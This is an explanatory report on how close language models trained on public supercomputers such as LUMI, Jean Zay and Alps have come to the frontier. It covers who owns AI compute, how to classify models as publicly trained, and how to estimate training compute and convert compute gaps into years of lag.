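# How close models trained on public supercomputers have come to the frontier of their time

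## Public supercomputers, training runs and the frontier

A public supercomputer belongs to a government body, a university or a consortium of them, and many research groups share it. Climate modellers, physicists and drug researchers have used such machines for decades. In recent years, teams at universities and state-backed laboratories have also used them to train large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay in France, Poro and OLMo on LUMI in Finland, and Apertus on Alps in Switzerland. Teuken in Germany and LLM-jp in Japan were also trained on public supercomputers.

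Private companies build the strongest language models. The frontier means the most capable models available from any developer on a given date. A publicly trained model is one whose main training run took place on a public supercomputer. A model that a government pays for but trains on rented commercial machines, as Abu Dhabi did with Falcon, is state-funded but not publicly trained. Because the frontier moves quickly, a fair comparison sets each publicly trained model against the models that existed when it was released.

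### Training a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion. The function takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training starts with random parameter values. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

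In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns from a large and varied collection of web pages, books and code. A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. In post-training, developers use example answers, ratings and practice problems to turn it into an assistant and, in newer models, to teach it to work through hard problems step by step. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers built Apertus, from start to finish: data preparation, the design of the model and its training recipe, pretraining, several phases of post-training, then evaluation and release. A model is therefore released some time after pretraining ends, and the frontier keeps moving in the meantime.

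The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU-hour is one accelerator working for one hour, and it is a common unit for time on public machines. Coles and colleagues report that the main run for the largest Apertus model lasted roughly three months and took over 6 million GPU-hours. That works out to about 2,800 chips running day and night.

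GPU-hours are a poor basis for comparing models, since an hour on a new chip can be worth several on an old one. Training compute avoids that problem. It is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in the final training run. Where a developer does not publish the figure, outsiders can estimate it:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of training × utilisation

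Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues assume an average of 40% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). An Nvidia H100, the most common training chip of 2024, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of AI work. A thousand H100s running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation therefore perform about 10^24 operations and use 720,000 GPU-hours.

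GPU counts reported for training runs on LUMI can be ambiguous. Its accelerator, the AMD MI250X, is a module with two processors, and according to LUMI's *GPU nodes* documentation the software treats each module as two GPUs. A run on "1,000 GPUs" could therefore have used 1,000 modules or 500, which changes the estimate of training compute by a factor of two.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

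Developers differ in how much of a model they release. With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama series, anyone can download the parameters (also called weights) and run or modify the model, though the training data and code may remain secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code.

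Coles and colleagues use this distinction to set Apertus apart from the open-weight releases of private companies, since its developers also published their data pipelines, training code and evaluation metrics. Full openness helps with measurement because outsiders can count the tokens used in training and check the training text for test questions, which would inflate the scores. It doesn't indicate that a model is more or less capable.

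### The machines and who may use them

A consortium of European countries and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking funded the public supercomputer LUMI. The European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* page describes EuroHPC as a joint initiative of the EU, European countries and private partners, in existence since 2018. The consortium and EuroHPC each own half of LUMI's resources, according to Sigma2, which handles Norway's part. Each country's share of the consortium's half depends on its contribution. Sweden paid about 3.5% of the funding and reserves a corresponding share for Swedish research, according to NAISS, the Swedish academic computing body. One Swedish call for proposals offered between 2.6 and 3 million GPU-hours on LUMI. The main Apertus run used at least twice that amount, though the comparison is loose because the chips differ.

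LUMI is open to academic, public and private users, according to its service description (LUMI, 2025). Users need an account and a project, for which they apply on an academic or a commercial basis, and their jobs then wait in a queue. In France, GENCI, the state body that buys research computers, allocates each successful project a fixed number of hours on one or more machines. Time on GENCI's Jean Zay is free for open research. CNRS, the French research organisation that runs the machine, reported in *Jean Zay supercomputer* (2025) that the number of AI projects on it rose from 72 in 2019 to more than 1,400 in 2024. These projects share the machine with work on climate, astronomy, new materials and many other subjects.

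Coles and colleagues describe commercial training clusters as uniform and single-purpose, whereas a centre like theirs must support many sciences on general-purpose equipment. Alps hosts weather prediction and conventional simulation alongside AI, on separate logical partitions. A company also decides how many chips a training run gets and for how long, whereas a research team has to request an allocation.

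The four machines in the table account for many of the publicly trained models. Two others also matter: JUWELS, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, and ABCI, which belongs to Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The chip counts for Jean Zay come from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics and include the extension that France inaugurated in 2025. BLOOM's developers had an older and smaller machine three years earlier. The MareNostrum 5 count comes from a weaker source, a copy of Wikipedia's article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

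| Machine | Public bodies behind it | Accelerators | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, France | GENCI (buyer), CNRS (operator) | 1,456 Nvidia H100, 416 A100, 1,832 V100 | 2019 |
| LUMI, Finland | EuroHPC and a consortium of countries; Finland's CSC (operator) | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 2022 |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | EuroHPC, Spain, Portugal and Turkey; Barcelona Supercomputing Center (operator) | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 2023 |
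| Alps, Switzerland | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,752 Nvidia GH200, plus smaller groups of other chips | 2024 |

These machines rank high on the TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU, in June 2026 JUPITER, a newer German machine, was fifth in the world, LUMI was eleventh and the accelerated part of MareNostrum 5 was sixteenth. But Pilz and colleagues explain why the ranking is a bad guide to AI performance. Entry is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to tie up a valuable cluster to run the test. The test also uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training needs 16 bits or fewer. Japan's Fugaku, a public machine without GPUs, comes close to Microsoft's Eagle on the TOP500 test, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

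### Who owns the computing power

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset to get around these problems. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it used chips suited to AI, stood on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. To find candidates, they ran automated Google searches over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and used a language model to extract machine names and chip counts from the results. They added entries from the TOP500 and from a database of notable AI models maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, then checked the candidates by hand. This gave about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and 2025. The ownership figures cover 470 systems, some of them older, that remained after the researchers removed duplicates, planned machines and doubtful cases. They classed a system as private if a company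 owns it, public if a government body or university does, and mixed if it is jointly owned or is a private project that drew more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

In 2019 public owners held about 60% of the total performance in the dataset, and companies less than 40%. By 2025 the public share had fallen to about 15% and the private share had risen to about 80%.

Public computing power kept growing in those years, but more slowly than private computing power. According to Epoch AI, public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by 2.7, which reversed their shares in six years. In March 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had 22% of the performance of the largest known private one, Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan cost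 $600 million and Colossus $7 billion. Colossus had 200,000 chips, so it could supply the 6 million GPU-hours of the main Apertus run in 30 hours. The operating AI supercomputers in the European Union that the dataset contains, public and private, had a combined capacity of about 50,000 H100s, a quarter of Colossus's.

Governments owned the biggest machines until quite recently, but that did not by itself make them leading model developers. Frontier, a public system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, led the dataset in June 2022 and again in June 2023. But Pilz and colleagues describe the leading public machines of 2019 as serving many scientific fields, and they note that industry systems ran the vast majority of AI training runs. They also cite a count by Besiroglu and colleagues in which academic institutions' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about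 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

These percentages are rough because the dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. According to the study, adding a single system can shift the distribution noticeably. Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes roughly 43% of Meta's H100s, less than 4% of Google's in-house chips and nothing from Apple. Companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the study probably understates the private share, and the public share may have fallen more steeply than it shows. A later count by Epoch AI, which tracks who acquires chips instead of looking for machines, puts the share of the world's AI compute held by five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

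Universities that don't own enough chips can rent them from a cloud company, but Pilz and colleagues think renting more than a few thousand, even briefly, is too expensive for most academic groups. For a large training run, an academic team without a wealthy sponsor mostly has to rely on public supercomputers.

### Can public compute bring a developer near the frontier?

People who disagree about much of AI policy have reason to ask how close models trained on public supercomputers come to the frontier. One group worries about dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. If an ordinary research allocation of computing time were enough to train a model close to the strongest, every country with a large scientific computer could add a developer to the handful that governments now watch. Publicly funded teams also often release their models'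 weights, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

Another group hopes for much the same thing, seeing a developer that answers to a university or a parliament and publishes its methods as a check on a few private firms. The EU's planned AI gigafactories reflect that hope. According to the think tank interface, each is to have capacity equal to at least 100,000 H100s for training and running frontier models, and a €20 billion fund is to cover about a third of the capital cost. Colossus had twice that minimum capacity in March 2025.

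The fear that public supercomputers will create dangerous new developers and the hope that they will produce an independent rival to the leading companies both have little force if publicly trained models trail far behind the frontier. Some supporters of public models make a case that doesn't depend on being near the frontier. Coles and colleagues justify Apertus by scientific reproducibility, national control and compliance with data rules, all of which a much weaker model could also provide.

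The training compute each model had, how long after the leading models it reached a given score, and whether its developer did this more than once show how close models trained on public supercomputers have come to the frontier. The answer also depends on which models count, and some cases are unclear. Pilz and colleagues' list of the 25 largest known training runs includes Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, with a note that it "likely used Leonardo", a public supercomputer in Bologna.

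## Deciding whether a model counts as publicly trained

Mistral is a private company. If it did train Mistral Large on Leonardo, the result was a publicly trained model under private direction. Mixed cases like this are common, because state institutes rent servers from Amazon, companies win free time on research machines and governments subsidise both. Three questions, asked in order, sort them out:

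1. Who owns the machine that did the main pretraining run?
2. Who paid for the computing time?
3. Who directed the project, which means choosing the training data, the size of the model and the date of release?

Whether a model counts as publicly trained depends on who owns the computer used for its main pretraining run. The aim is to find out how far a developer can get on a public supercomputer, and a model trained on Amazon's servers gives no evidence about that, whoever paid Amazon. The main pretraining run is used because, for every model in the table below, it took most of the compute and gave the model most of its abilities. The country where the computer is located doesn't settle whether a model is publicly trained. Pilz and colleagues caution that location does not necessarily determine who uses a supercomputer, since many are available remotely through cloud services.

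Payment is harder to trace, because users of a public machine often receive no bill. According to EuroHPC JU, even companies use the EU's machines free of charge. In return, users acknowledge the machine in their publications, take part in events that publicise the results and file a final report. Taxpayers still fund those hours, because they pay to buy and run the machine. But on the EU's planned AI infrastructure, start-ups would pay nothing for "innovation purposes" and commercial users would pay for what they use, according to a European Commission spokesperson cited in *Europe's AI U-turn raises doubts, hopes* (Struta, 2025). A company that paid by the hour could therefore produce a publicly trained model that no government had funded.

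It matters who directed the project because the team that trains a large model learns things it can use on the next one. If a company ran the project, that experience stays with the company.

The table applies the questions to eight names. Some cover a family of models, and the answers can differ within a family.

| Model | Owner of the machine | Who paid for compute | Who directed the project | Class |
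|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | French public bodies (Jean Zay) | French state, through a grant of hours | BigScience, an open research collaboration that the company Hugging Face coordinated | Publicly trained |
| Falcon 40B and 180B | Amazon | Abu Dhabi government | Technology Innovation Institute, a state institute | State-funded only |
| Poro | EuroHPC and a consortium of countries (LUMI) | The same public bodies, through an allocation | Silo AI, a Finnish company, with the University of Turku | Publicly trained |
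| OLMo 7B (2024) | LUMI's owners for one copy, a private company for the other | Public bodies for the LUMI copy, private sources for the other | Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit | LUMI copy publicly trained |
| Teuken | Jülich research centre (JUWELS) | German public funds | OpenGPT-X, a consortium under the Fraunhofer research organisation | Publicly trained |
| EuroLLM | EuroHPC, Spain, Portugal and Turkey (MareNostrum 5) | The same public bodies, through an allocation | European universities and companies, including the Portuguese firm Unbabel | Publicly trained |
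| LLM-jp | Japanese universities for the early 13B model, commercial cloud companies for the 172B model | Japanese public funds | National Institute of Informatics, a state institute | 13B publicly trained, 172B state-funded only |
| Apertus | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (Alps) | Swiss public funds | The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the supercomputing centre | Publicly trained |

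### The hard cases

Poro counts as publicly trained even though a company led the work. LUMI's owners supplied the computing time, and Silo AI had to make its software run on the same chips that every other user had. Silo told Sifted that training a language model on LUMI had been extremely expensive because the machine does not use Nvidia chips, the industry's standard. Poro is therefore good evidence of what LUMI could do, but weaker evidence that public computing time builds lasting public expertise, because the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo in 2024.

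The French software company Linagora led a similar project to build the language model Lucie-7B. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) credits a grant of computing time from GENCI and IDRIS, the CNRS centre that runs Jean Zay. It also credits technical guidance from engineers at Hugging Face.

The EU has also run competitions for companies. Cineca, the computing centre that operates Leonardo, offered up to four winners of its *Large AI Grand Challenge* 2 million GPU-hours each. Entrants had to be start-ups or other small firms and had to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters from scratch on LUMI or Leonardo. Four winners, including Unbabel and the Latvian translation company Tilde, shared 8 million GPU-hours and €1 million, according to LUMI. Any model that met the competition's terms would count as publicly trained.

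The hours alone don't show what a winner produced. The French company Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, also received support from the competition. According to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*, the first model with the company's new design has 3.6 billion parameters, with larger versions to follow. That is about an eighth of the size that the competition required.

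The Allen Institute for AI trained its first 7-billion-parameter OLMo twice, to check that its code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia chips. It trained one copy on LUMI, which has AMD chips, and the other on an Nvidia cluster provided by MosaicML. Each copy had its own complete pretraining run, so each is classified separately. The institute trained the next generation, OLMo 2, on private machines, so the LUMI copy is the publicly trained member of the family. When a developer splits a single run between a public and a private machine, it is sensible to classify the model by the machine that performed most of the operations.

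The rule isn't needed when every machine used is public. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open multilingual models, announced that it had received over 10 million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. Its models will count as publicly trained however it divides the work among them. But those hours are spread over four machines with different chips, and over several models, so they don't amount to one run of that size.

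Falcon meets every criterion except public ownership of the computer. The Technology Innovation Institute rented chips from Amazon, so it avoided the allocations, queues and unfamiliar hardware that might hold back a team on a public supercomputer. Falcon is therefore evidence of what a government can achieve by renting commercial servers, rather than by using a public supercomputer.

The largest LLM-jp model, with 172 billion parameters, belongs in the same class. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained the 13-billion-parameter model of 2023 on mdx, a computing platform shared by a group of Japanese universities and research institutes. It trained the larger model on commercial cloud servers, and government programmes covered the cost. One of these programmes, the economy ministry's GENIAC, also subsidised cloud time for private start-ups. If a subsidy were enough to make a model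 publicly trained, the models those start-ups trained with it would count too, although they were not trained on a public supercomputer.

### Private models adapted on public machines

A common error is to credit a public supercomputer with a model that somebody else pretrained. Developers often fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of text. The result gets a new name and often a national label, but most of its ability comes from the original pretraining.

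EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale* describes a plan by the European Commission's translation department to create a "new large language model" for the EU's official languages. But the department proposed to continue pretraining an existing model, using text from Euramis, the EU institutions' translation database. It received 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo for the year from July 2024, or 200,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. The main Apertus run used about 30 times as many GPU-hours, on newer chips.

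Company projects can be much smaller. Uhura Solutions, which makes software for the financial sector, received 4,500 node-hours on Leonardo, or 18,000 GPU-hours, according to EuroCC's *Uhura Solutions Awarded Extension and Additional HPC Resources on Leonardo Supercomputer*. The company's plans include methods that adjust only a small part of an open model.

An acknowledgement of public computing time doesn't show whether a model was pretrained from scratch. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, acknowledges PLGrid, Poland's public research computing network, for facilities under two grants. Lucie's developers thank GENCI and IDRIS in much the same words. But they pretrained Lucie from scratch, while Bielik's developers started from Mistral 7B, added layers to it and continued the training on a collection rich in Polish text. Bielik's scores therefore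 reflect Mistral's pretraining as well as the work on PLGrid.

A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can help show whether the model was adapted from an existing one. A model can only process text cut by the tokenizer it was trained with, so developers who adapt an existing model usually keep its tokenizer. Lucie's developers trained their own.

### Small grants to companies that later grow

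The other error is to treat a company's early public grant as the source of its later models. Mistral is the best documented example. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, four months after it began work. In its announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company thanked the American cloud provider CoreWeave for its help with "our cluster" and the operators of Leonardo for "their resources and help".

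Later accounts disagree about how much Leonardo contributed. Struta writes that Mistral built the model on Leonardo and that the company did not reply to a request for comment. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds* quotes Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, as saying that Mistral's models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure", but this is a marketing page and Lacroix does not specify which models he means. The 2023 acknowledgement is the best evidence because Mistral published it with the model and credited both suppliers. It would fit a main run on CoreWeave's chips, with experiments or part of the training on Leonardo.

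None of these sources gives the size of the grant, but we can calculate a ceiling. In *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, Mensch recalled to the investor Elad Gil that the company started with no GPUs, trained the 7B model on about 500 and took roughly four months from founding to launch. Five hundred GPUs running for all four months would have supplied 1.4 million GPU-hours. The real total must be well below that, since Mistral was still acquiring GPUs.

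So even if every hour came from Leonardo, Mistral received less computing time than a single winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge did. Leonardo's Nvidia A100 chips peak at about 3 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, 1.4 million hours on them would yield about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is below the total that a thousand H100s perform in a month.

Mensch attributed the larger models that followed to private money. He told Gil that Mistral first worked on efficiency, then raised another round of funding and increased its compute. CoreWeave says it signed its first contract with Mistral for H100s in 2023 and built newer clusters for the company over the next two years. Pilz and colleagues write that Mistral Large "likely" used Leonardo, but this is a guess about a model whose developer has published few details. Without a record of hours used on Leonardo,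 Mistral Large should count as privately trained.

For some start-ups, the timing of a grant could matter more than the number of hours, because a few weeks on a free machine might let them train a first model that attracts investors. Leonardo probably did no more than speed up Mistral's start, since the company's CoreWeave contract from the same year suggests that it could already get chips commercially.

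### Narrow and wide definitions

In the later comparisons, BLOOM, Poro, the copy of OLMo 7B trained on LUMI, Teuken, EuroLLM, the LLM-jp models trained on public machines and Apertus count as publicly trained. Falcon and the 172-billion-parameter LLM-jp model count only as state-funded.

A stricter definition would require the answer to all three questions to be "public". Apertus would pass, and so would Teuken unless the companies in its consortium disqualified it. BLOOM would fail because a company coordinated the collaboration, and Poro because a company led it. Whether public compute had ever come near the frontier would then depend almost entirely on Apertus, a Swiss project.

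Including state-funded models would add Falcon 180B, which used far more compute than any publicly trained model in the table before Apertus. It would be the strongest candidate of 2023. But a good result for Falcon would be little help to a government deciding whether its existing research machine is enough, because Abu Dhabi did not train Falcon on one.

The widest definition would include any developer that had ever received public computing time. Mistral would then qualify, and its increasingly strong models would make publicly supported developers look much closer to the frontier. But that would be mostly because of models trained on chips that Mistral rented with investors' money.

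Current EU plans will produce more mixed cases. Cineca describes a 2026 competition for a model of at least 400 billion parameters, in which a private company must lead the winning project. The winner will receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for a year. Its model will count as publicly trained under the ownership test but not under the stricter one. Models from the planned AI gigafactories may fail even the ownership test, because private investors are to provide most of the capital.

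## Comparing training compute with the largest runs of the same date

The 2026 competition that Cineca describes requires a model of at least 400 billion parameters. The computing needed for a training run depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can take more operations than a large one trained on little. A fair comparison with the frontier therefore needs an estimate of training compute.

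### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method counts operations. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is two operations. This step is the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training program works back through the model to find out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why that costs about twice as much: at each layer the program does two calculations of about the same size as the forward one, the first for the layer's parameters and the second for its inputs. Each token therefore takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter:

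training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developers run the same text through the model several times, every pass counts toward the training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

The other method is the hardware formula from the first section, with GPU-hours × 3,600 in place of chips × seconds. The formula can also be used to work out GPT-3's GPU-hours from its operation count. The Nvidia V100, a common training chip of the time, peaks at 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI cites a paper by Patterson and colleagues for GPT-3's utilisation of about 25%. At that rate, 3.15 × 10^23 operations take about 2.8 million V100-hours. Someone who knew the hours but assumed 40% utilisation would estimate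 5 × 10^23 operations, which is 60% too high.

That is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer publishes enough detail. *Estimation*, its guide to filling gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30–50% as the usual utilisation for large training runs. Some sources also count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI and the chipmakers count two, so mixing the conventions puts a comparison off by a factor of two.

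### Mixture-of-experts models

The factor of 6 applies to a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead. Their layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic on that token, so the calculation should count only the active parameters.

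Counting all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones can greatly change the result. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Its developers pretrained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with all of them, 18 times as much. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the pretraining.

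The 400-billion-parameter target is just as ambiguous. Training a dense model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while training a mixture-of-experts model with the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek's would take only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The largest known runs

The table lists the largest runs used as reference points in later comparisons. The GPT-3 figure comes from the operation count above, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

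| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports about hardware and duration |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | about 4.6 × 10^26 | Known details of the training hardware |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Grok-3's resources, scaled up by assumption |

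The series has gaps. Several companies trained models larger than GPT-3 before GPT-4 came out, so for a model released in 2022, a comparison with GPT-3 gives the minimum distance from the largest run and a comparison with GPT-4 gives the maximum. The range is narrower for 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP, so the largest known run of 2024 used an amount of compute between GPT-4's and 10^26 FLOP.

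Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry. It expects a "Confident" figure to be within a factor of 3 of the truth 90% of the time, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is labelled "Speculative". Each label is based on the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and size of the training text), so the compute figure may be more accurate than its label suggests. Publicly trained models usually come with published parameter and token counts, so most of the error in a comparison comes from the private model.

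The estimates for xAI's models are also rough. Epoch AI calculates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 40 times as many as the main Apertus run. At 40% utilisation, that comes to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 5 × 10^26, the chips would have had to run at about 56% of peak, which is above Epoch AI's usual range.

For some closed models, Epoch AI has no usable information about hardware or data, so it estimates training compute from test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores it knows, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a given score would normally require. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to scores, since the estimates are themselves based on scores. The same problem would arise if a publicly trained model's gap to the frontier in compute and its gap in test scores were both calculated from the same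 scores.

There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026, and Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs are from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, which is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. If 100,000 of them ran for three months at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 operations, but OpenAI has not published how long the run took. Comparing a 2026 model with Grok 4 therefore probably understates how far the model is from the frontier.

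### Turning a compute ratio into years

The compute ratio is the training compute of the largest known run at a model's release date, divided by the model's own training compute. A ratio of 25 means the model used a twenty-fifth as much compute as the largest run.

A ratio is easier to interpret as a delay. Suppose the largest runs grow by a factor g each year. Then t years ago the largest run was g^t times smaller than today's. A model with a compute ratio R is level with the largest run of the time when g^t was equal to R, which gives:

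years behind = ln(R) / ln(g)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that uses 1/25 as much compute as the largest is ln(25) / ln(5) = 2 years behind.

Estimates of the growth rate vary. Epoch AI's fivefold figure has a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and its median projection of model counts uses 4.6. Pilz and colleagues estimate 4.1 for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010. The table shows the delay in years at different growth rates.

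| Yearly growth | 10 times smaller | 25 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 4.6 times | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 times | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The reference series provides a check on the formula. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, a model with GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have had a ratio of 25. With fivefold annual growth, the formula puts that model two years behind. GPT-4 had come out two years and four months earlier, which fits growth of about four times a year.

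The choice of growth rate matters less than the uncertainty about the largest run's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 in that estimate shifts the calculated lag by about eight months, and a factor of 10 shifts it by 17 months. If the error could be a factor of 31, a model that seems two years behind could be level with the largest run or more than four years behind it. At best, this method can give the lag to about the nearest half-year, and only when the estimate of the largest run is reasonably good.

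Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading public systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. If a team always gets the same share of such a machine for the same number of weeks, the compute of its training runs grows at that rate too. Its compute ratio then rises by a factor of 5 / 1.9 ≈ 2.6 each year, which by the formula puts it about seven months further behind annually. To avoid this, the team would have to get a larger share of the machine or train for longer.

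### What the compute ratio leaves out

The ratio covers only the final training run, but developers also use computing time for experiments, such as testing designs and training recipes at a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. The difference in total computing resources between a company and a university team may therefore be larger than the ratio of their final runs, and a company that can run more experiments has a better chance of finding a good recipe.

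Better methods can make up for less compute. The clearest case is reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning done in post-training, which rewards a model for solving practice problems correctly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that techniques from around September 2024 let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain performs as well overall as one that costs $200 million, and each costs $2 million to post-train. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the test.

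OpenAI probably built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5, which it had released a few months earlier. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had little time, and applying the new post-training at scale to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably used more compute in total if experiments are counted. The ratio of OpenAI's training compute to that of the largest run of the same date fell that year, although OpenAI released a stronger model.

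Companies other than OpenAI also limited their training compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3's estimated compute is nearly eight times that. Comparing a public model from early 2025 with the largest run could therefore overstate its compute lag behind the strongest models by about 15 months.

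Algorithmic progress also means that a model two years behind the frontier in training compute can be less than two years behind in ability. A university team that starts work in 2025 can use methods that nobody had published in 2023, so with GPT-4's training compute it should be able to make a better model than GPT-4.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the estimates. The operation count covers only pretraining tokens, which caused little error when most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. For newer models, the count can omit a large part of the total. A GPU-hour count includes the missing part but may overstate it, because reinforcement learning tends to keep chips less busy than pretraining does.

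Two models with the same training compute can also differ widely in ability because of their training text. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, whether the token comes from spam or a textbook. Developers may also train on text that a larger model wrote. Epoch AI raises, but does not settle, the question of whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If a publicly trained model learned partly from a private model's output, the usual calculation would leave out the private company's compute.

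### Epoch AI's top-ten rule

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The rule is easy to apply to old models, and the threshold rises as companies train larger ones. But it doesn't measure how capable the models are.

A large run can produce a disappointing model. Epoch AI points to Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat the best rival models on tests. GPT-4.5 was also disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Poor data or weak post-training doesn't remove a model from the top ten, which is ranked by training compute. A government could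 get a model onto the list by paying for enough chips, even if few people found it useful.

A compute comparison can also make a model look further behind the frontier than it is. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was among the strongest open-weight models of 2025, but its pretraining used about 1/140 of the compute estimated for Grok-3.

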